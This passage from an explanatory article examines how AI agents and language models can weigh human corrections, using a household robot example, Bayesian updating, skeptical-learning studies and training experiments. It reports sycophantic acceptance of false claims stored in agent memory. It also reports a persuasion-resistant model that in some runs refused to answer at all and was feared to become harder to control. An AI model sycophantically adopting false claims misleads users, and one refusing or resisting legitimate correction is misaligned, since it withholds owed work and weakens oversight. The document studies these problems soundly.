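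This finding is compatible with either account of the cause, because it concerns how trained models represent sycophancy, not which stage of training produced it. It also means that a developer who makes a model less likely to echo opinions can't assume the model will also resist false claims about the world.

### False beliefs that last

Most of these tests end when the model gives its second answer. If a model accepts a false medical claim in one conversation, the claim doesn't carry over to the next user. But an agent with a lasting world model may store the claim and plan from it for months.

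Even a low acceptance rate could matter. If an agent had an independent 7% chance of accepting each false correction, ten of them would have about a 50% chance of leaving at least one false belief in its model. A user who repeats the same mistaken objection may also give the agent several chances to accept it.

*PersistBench* (2026) found that most language models very often endorsed beliefs that the user had stated earlier and the system had stored in memory. Switching the memory off substantially reduced the problem. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) provides a way to compare memory systems on this problem. It places a user's earlier belief in memory, retrieves it for a new task, and checks whether the agent makes more errors than with no memory or with the full conversation.

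Storing a statement can also make it look better supported than it was. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined how two personal agents stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged. Of the proposals they stored, the agents recorded between 86% and 100% as confirmed information. These proposals weren't corrections, but a correction could be stored the same way. For example, a visitor's guess that the Fetch needn't tuck its arm might be stored as fact, with no record of who said it or how sure she was.

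Later evidence doesn't always remove an error. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory placed it in a bathroom with a pot of unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The updated memory had the right room but kept the false claim about the pot. Later that claim disappeared without explicit correction, and the room became wrong again. This is one case, and no user had supplied the false claims, but it shows that an agent can lose a correction after making it.

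A planning model is more stable than this kind of memory, but that stability is a disadvantage when a stored belief is false. How long the false belief lasts depends partly on the kind of error.

If the visitor persuades the Fetch that it can drive with its arm out, the robot may soon fall over, which would be evidence against her claim. But if she falsely convinces it that it can't use the ramp to the kitchen, it will take the longer route through the hall, and its deliveries will still succeed. Because it never tries the ramp, it will get no evidence that she was wrong.

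## How can an agent accept true corrections and turn down false ones?

An agent can treat a correction as evidence and change its belief more when the person is more likely to be right. This lets it fix mistakes it would keep if it rejected every correction, while making it harder to mislead than if it accepted them all.

### The drawer as a question of evidence

The drawer makes a convenient constructed example. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.1 to the drawer being closed, so it thinks the drawer is probably open. The user says it is closed. If people report such things correctly 95% of the time, whether the drawer is open or closed, Bayes' rule gives the robot's new belief:

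P(closed | she says "closed") = (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

The numerator is the chance that the drawer is closed and she says so. The denominator adds the chance that it is open and she says "closed" by mistake. If people were right only 70% of the time, the probability that the drawer is closed would be 0.21 after her correction, and the robot should still think it is open.

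The robot could then take a second look with a camera that is right 90% of the time.

| How often people are right | Before she speaks | After she says "closed" | If the camera also shows "closed" | If the camera shows "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

Even a fairly unreliable person's statement gives the robot some evidence. Without it, a camera image of a closed drawer would raise the robot's belief only to 0.5.

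In this example, someone who is right 95% of the time is wrong in about a third of the cases where she contradicts the robot. If the robot's 0.1 is accurate, the drawer is open nine times out of ten, so most of her statements agree with the robot, and her few mistakes are among the disagreements.

These calculations assume that the sources make unrelated errors. If glare on the drawer caused an error in the first picture, another picture from the same place may repeat it. Repetition by the same person is also weak evidence. If the robot counted three identical statements from the person who is right 70% of the time as independent, its belief would rise from 0.1 to 0.59, even though the second and third statements added nothing new.

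Belief-revision theory, a branch of logic, covers a similar choice without probabilities. In its standard account, the agent always accepts a new statement and gives up any beliefs that conflict with it. The repair programs that treat every plan as a requirement work this way. In 2001, Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues proposed credibility-limited revision, in which the agent first checks whether the statement belongs to a set it considers credible. If so, it revises its beliefs as usual, and if not, it leaves them unchanged. A designer could define that set by who made the statement and what it is about. Either way, the agent accepts a statement completely or not at all, so it can't record that the drawer is now 68% likely to be closed.

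### How reliable is this person?

The figures of 95% and 70% are invented. A real robot would have to estimate them, and one way it could do so is by tracking how often the person has been right. *Skeptical Learning* (2022) describes an algorithm that learns where a phone's owner is from sensor readings and the owner's answers. The algorithm starts with a confidence of 1 in the user and 0 in itself. It then replaces each value with a running average of how often the user's or its own recent labels proved correct, keeping a separate average for each label.

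A robot could likewise keep a separate reliability score for each kind of claim. The wheelchair user can see the drawer beside her, so she should be highly reliable about whether it is open. What the Fetch needs before it drives depends on its weight and balance. A visitor can't see these, but a technician may know more about them than the robot's model contains. With a single score, a visitor's mistakes about balance would count against her when she talks about drawers.

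The robot should score her only on claims that a later observation or trial has settled. If it counted her as wrong whenever she disagreed with its model, her score would fall each time she corrected a real error, and the robot would listen to her less and less.

The robot's confidence in its own belief matters just as much. If it is 99% sure that driving requires a tucked arm, and a visitor who is right about such things 60% of the time disagrees, it should still be 98.5% sure. But an ordinary planning model doesn't contain probabilities, so someone has to supply the 99%. A precondition that explains several past falls deserves more confidence than one that a language model guessed.

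### When is it worth checking?

A test takes time, and sometimes its result can't change what the robot should do. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) values a test by how much it lowers the expected cost of the robot's best option, minus the test's own cost.

For example, suppose the robot wants a spoon from the drawer. Reaching into the drawer when it is closed causes 10 units of damage and delay, while pulling the handle first causes 2 units whether or not the drawer is closed. These numbers are invented.

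| Expected cost | Belief in "closed" is 0.21 | Belief in "closed" is 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach straight in | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Pull the handle first | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Look again, then take the cheaper option | 0.7 | 1.96 |

A second look is worth about 1.3 units after a correction from the less reliable person, but only 0.04 after one from the more reliable person. After the more reliable person's correction, the robot would reach straight in only if the camera showed "open", and even then its average loss would be 1.9 units, barely less than from pulling the handle. The less reliable person's correction also changes the robot's best action without convincing it. At a probability of 0.1, reaching straight in would have lost only 1 unit on average, but at 0.21, pulling the handle loses slightly less.

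Some checks are dangerous. If a visitor says that the Fetch robot doesn't need to tuck its arm, the robot could test her claim by driving with its arm out, but it might topple. Simulating the drive in its planning model would be safe but useless, because she disputes that model. The robot should therefore check a claim that removes a precondition before relying on it. If she instead says that the ramp is unsafe, the robot can take the longer route at once, but it should also plan to test the ramp later, because its ordinary deliveries won't.

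Agents that answer questions can look for written evidence. Tran tested how much this helps by giving four language models one retrieved sentence after they had answered. When the sentence contained the right answer, the models corrected 67% to 76% of the answers that were still wrong after an earlier request to answer again, compared with 2% to 12% when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also lowered accuracy on answers that had been right, from 100% to between 30% and 78%, depending on the model.

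Showing the model only passages that contain the right answer would help, but a working system can't filter this way because the right answer is unknown. Tran tried showing only passages that contained the model's own answer, and the models corrected just 2% to 12% of their errors. The low rate is unsurprising because such a filter tends to remove the evidence against a mistake. In a correction dialogue, the agent could search for passages that mention either its own answer or the person's, and compare them.

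### Asking for a reason

A reason gives the agent more to check than a bare claim does. If the visitor says that the Fetch can drive with its arm out "because the base is heavy", the robot can infer that the base should have kept it upright on earlier trips too. If the robot has a record of falling with its arm out on a level floor, her reason is probably wrong. If she says instead that someone fitted a heavier base yesterday, the old falls don't count against her claim, and the robot can ask a technician or look up its own specification.

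An agent should check whether the reason given for a correction is true, because detailed arguments persuade language models even when they are false. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) gives an example in which one model correctly answers that Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley in 1931. Another replies that it happened in 1998, when Rolls-Royce bought the luxury car division of Vickers. A model trained to accept persuasion apologises, adopts the wrong date and repeats the false story about Vickers. An agent could have looked up that sale before changing its answer.

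Asking for a reason adds a turn to the dialogue, and some people who are right can't explain why. For example, a user who has seen the Fetch fall may know nothing about its centre of gravity. If the robot required an explanation, it would lose her correction, so a missing reason should count only slightly against a claim. None of the experiments described here measures how well an agent can tell true corrections from false ones by testing people's reasons.

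### Questioning suspicious answers

An agent can also ask the person again when her answer looks wrong. Zeni, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge*, with students who reported on their behaviour through a phone app. The students made many mistakes, and they differed so much from each other that Zeni and colleagues thought no single approach would suit them all.

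The method is known as skeptical learning. In the version that *Skeptical Learning* describes, the machine first trains on every answer without questioning any. Later it compares each answer with its own prediction. "Bus" and "vehicle" don't conflict, because one includes the other. If the two labels do conflict, the machine challenges the user when

*c*(machine) × *f* > θ × *c*(user)

where each *c* is that party's record on the label it gave, *f* is how strongly the sensor readings support the machine's label, and θ is a threshold. Suppose θ is 0.8, the machine's record is 0.8 and *f* is 0.9, so the left side is 0.72. A user with a record of 0.95 makes the right side 0.76, and the machine accepts her answer. If her record drops to 0.8, the right side is 0.64, and it asks her to reconsider. It then accepts whatever she says.

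This works for slips of attention, as its designers intended. It does little against a sincere false belief, because the visitor who thinks the Fetch can drive with its arm out will answer "Yes, I'm sure."

According to *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021), a wrong label that the machine accepts during the early period of trust can make similar wrong labels look right later, so the machine never questions them. One remedy is for the machine to show a past example that supports its doubt whenever it questions a label. If the example is wrong, the user can correct it.

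An overconfident machine has the opposite problem. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes*, found that the original learner, a random forest, was often very sure of itself about situations unlike any it had seen. Such a learner may stop asking for the labels it needs and keep challenging a user who has a good record. They replaced it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples. When the two labels conflict, the new learner challenges the user with probability

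γ = Φ(δ / σ)

where δ is the gap between its scores for its own label and for the user's, σ is its uncertainty, and Φ turns the ratio into a probability. A large gap and low uncertainty bring γ close to 1. But the machine's own label is the one with the highest score, so for labels it already knows, δ can't be negative and γ can't fall below 0.5. Even a very unsure machine therefore challenges about half of the answers that it disagrees with. *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs* (2022) uses a simpler measure of suspicion, the probability of the machine's label minus that of the user's. This is close to zero when the machine can hardly tell the two apart.

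Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues tested their learner on artificial data with simulated users who gave wrong labels 10% or 40% of the time. It always did better than a learner that never challenged them, and it needed only 10 to 20 extra questions. Its accuracy was close to that of a learner that challenged every time. The random forest did about 5% better when users made few mistakes and examples arrived in random order, but it failed in the other conditions.

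The simulated users never changed a correct label to a wrong one when the machine challenged it. Real people sometimes give up a correct judgement when a machine disagrees, so these results may overstate the benefit of challenging users' labels.

### Four weeks with real users

Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025), in *Help the machine to help you*, put the Gaussian process version on students' own phones. For the first three weeks, the app asked them every half hour where they were. In the second and third weeks, it also sent its challenges together at 7 p.m. each day. In the last week, it only asked them to mark which of its predictions were wrong. Fifty-eight students supplied data, though some left before the end.

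On most days, more than half of the challenges went unanswered. Some never arrived because the phone was offline, and others expired before the student replied. When students did reply, they accepted the machine's label 25% of the time, kept their own about 60% of the time, and gave a third label 15% of the time. On average, the learner predicted no better than one that sent no challenges.

This is weaker evidence against skeptical learning than it may seem, because Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues scored the two learners against the students' own labels. If a student insisted on a wrong answer, the machine's correct answer counted as an error. The students may also have made few mistakes, since the app asked only about location. Earlier work by Zeni and colleagues suggests that challenging users helps most when they are inattentive or predictable, neither helps nor harms when they are reliable,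 and fails when they are "tricky".

### Leaving the repair undecided

An agent can sometimes act before deciding whether a correction is true. After the person tells the faulty Fetch robot that its plan fails and shows it a plan that includes tucking its arm, four possible edits to its model remain. Her plan works under all four edits and in the unedited model. The robot can therefore tuck its arm and deliver the block safely without choosing an edit or deciding whether she is right, though the tuck is a wasted movement if she is wrong.

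Hwang and Won tested a method built on this idea on 24 simulated devices. Each device has two stages, and a hidden rule determines which settings each stage accepts. The controller starts with wrong versions of both rules and six observations of each stage. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, proposed one repair per rule and fully recovered 16 of the 48 rules. Hwang and Won also listed every other repair that fitted the observations and could be written in a small formal language.

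The controller gives each repair *h* a weight *w*(*h*). To predict whether a stage will accept a setting *q*, it adds up the weights of the repairs that say it will:

*p*(*q*) = Σ *w*(*h*) *h*(*q*)

where *h*(*q*) is 1 if repair *h* accepts the setting and 0 if not. It then picks the cheapest route on average, counting the risk that the route fails and it has to pay 8 units for a backup. Whenever it sees a stage accept or reject a setting, it drops the repairs that predicted otherwise.

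Over 1,536 separate decisions, relying on the language model's repair alone cost 9,227 units. Giving that repair half the weight and splitting the other half equally among all the compatible repairs cost 9,030, about 2% less. This weighting lowered the cost on eight devices, raised it on nine and left it unchanged on seven.

When each test cost 0.25 units, testing lowered the mixture's cost by another 8%. When the cost of a test also included resetting the device and preparing it, the benefit disappeared on separate tasks. The benefit returned when the controller did 64 jobs in a row on each device, because it could apply what it had learned to later jobs.

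| Starting weights | Tests per device | Total cost over all jobs | Wrong language-model repairs exposed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on the language model's repair | 0 | 8,500 | 16 |
| Half on the language model's repair | 4 | 8,069 | 25 |
| Equal for all repairs | 0 | 7,960 | 30 |
| Equal for all repairs | 4 | 7,978 | 29 |

The controller with equal weights and no tests learned most of what it needed from ordinary work. It used the backup immediately on 571 jobs, compared with 741 for the controller that favoured the language model's repair and ran no tests, so it tried more routes and found more errors. The more confident controller avoided the situations that would have proved it wrong, like the robot that stops using the ramp. The difference between these two controllers is statistically clear, but the difference between the equal-weight controller and the one that favoured the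 repair and ran four tests is not.

No person corrected anything in this experiment, and every observation was accurate. The controller permanently drops a repair after one conflicting observation, so if it treated a person's mistaken statement as an observation, it could discard the true repair. Lowering the weight of each repair the person contradicts, as in the drawer example, would avoid this. Listing every possible repair also becomes harder as models grow, and the benefit of keeping them all was less certain with a larger set of rules. In that test, keeping all the repairs predicted 599 of 768 outcomes correctly, compared with 568 for the single repair, but Hwang and Won couldn't establish that it reduced costs.

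### Recording who said what

Some false corrections will get through any check, so the agent should be able to remove them later. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* lists easy reversal of changes among its design principles. For a robot, this would mean storing each correction with the speaker, the date, the situation, the entry it replaced and any evidence gathered since. If the robot has recorded that a visitor called the ramp unsafe in March and that nobody has confirmed it, rather than only that the ramp is closed, it has a reason to check and knows whom to ask and what to test.

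To undo a correction, an agent may have to reverse later changes that depended on it as well as restore the old entry. Suppose the robot accepts a false statement about tucking, and a repair program then makes a second edit to fit the first. Undoing only the first edit would leave the second with no purpose. It would be safer to return to the model from before the false statement and compute the repairs again from the remaining evidence. The table-wiping robot would also have to delete the examples it inferred from a mistaken remark. TeachMe could simply delete a sentence from its memory. A neural network trained on the correction is the hardest to fix because the effects spread across its weights, so its developers may have to retrain it.

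Such records take up storage and include who said what in someone's home. They protect only against errors that somebody eventually notices.

### Training a model to do both

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to teach language models when to change their answers. They had two small models discuss trivia questions, with instructions to argue from logic, emotion or authority, or to be open or resistant to persuasion. At each turn the models produced several replies, which made a branching tree of possible conversations. The score of a reply *y* was

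*s*(*y*) = correct(*y*) + Σ *s*(*y′*)

where correct(*y*) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies *y′* that directly follow it. A reply such as "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led to right answers later.

They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies at the same point in a dialogue. They trained one version only on examples of accepting a true correction, another only on examples of resisting a false one, and a third on equal numbers of both. The table shows how often each version answered correctly on new trivia dialogues.

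| Model and training | After a false correction | After a true correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, no extra training | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, accepting only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resisting only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, both | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B, no extra training | 25% | 66% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B, accepting only | 21% | 63% | 42% |
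| Mistral-7B, resisting only | 65% | 22% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B, both | 53% | 59% | 56% |

Balanced training gave the best average for both models and for a third, Llama-3.1-8B. The larger of the first two improved at both accepting true corrections and resisting false ones. Mistral became much better at resisting false corrections but slightly worse at accepting true ones.

The resist-only version of the large model rejected or failed to use most true corrections, which a test with only false corrections would not have shown. On a separate set of misleading arguments, it adopted false claims 15% of the time, compared with 23% for the balanced version and 61% for the original. In some training runs, it learned to refuse to answer at all.

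The balanced models seem to decide by comparing how plausible the two answers are. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether the 8B model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave its own answer and the alternative. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference.

Judging corrections by their plausibility works well for trivia, where a model may recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. It could work badly for facts that only the person knows. A language model has no particular reason to find it plausible that the Fetch robot must lower its torso before driving, or that the plates are in the dishwasher today. The model might therefore turn down the corrections it most needs. The training and test dialogues were all between language models, so the results don't show how the trained models would respond to people. Stengel-Eskin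 and colleagues also warn that resistance to persuasion could make models more stubborn and harder to control.

### What it costs to resist

We can use the drawer example to compare several rules on both kinds of mistake. Suppose each person contradicts the robot 100 times, each time with a claim that the robot had given a probability of 0.1. About 68 of the corrections from the 95% person are true, and about 21 of those from the 70% person. Suppose also that half of each person's false statements are slips that she would take back if the robot asked "Are you sure?", and that she never takes back a true one.

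| The robot's rule | 95% person: false accepted | 95% person: true turned down | 70% person: false accepted | 70% person: true turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every correction | 32 | 0 | 79 | 0 |
| Turn down every correction | 0 | 68 | 0 | 21 |
| Ask "Are you sure?" and accept the reply | 16 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Accept only if the camera agrees | 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 |

Rejecting corrections can be riskier than accepting them. With the more reliable person, a robot that rejects every correction makes twice as many mistakes as one that accepts them all. Using the camera works best with either person, but many corrections are about things a camera can't show, such as what driving requires.

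The table also leaves out the effort of correcting a robot that resists. Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues acknowledge that some students in the four-week phone study may have rejected the machine's label simply because the challenges annoyed them. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired their resist-only model with a smaller untrained one, the resist-only model usually disrupted the discussion by always disagreeing, and it lowered the smaller model's accuracy.

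*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* recommends always honouring feedback, because people whose feedback has no effect may stop giving it. The Fetch can take the visitor's advice seriously without accepting it and driving with its arm out, which the recommendation would require if taken literally. The robot could tell her that it has recorded what she said, that it will keep tucking its arm because it has fallen before, and that it will ask the technician. If she turns out to be right, it should tell her so.
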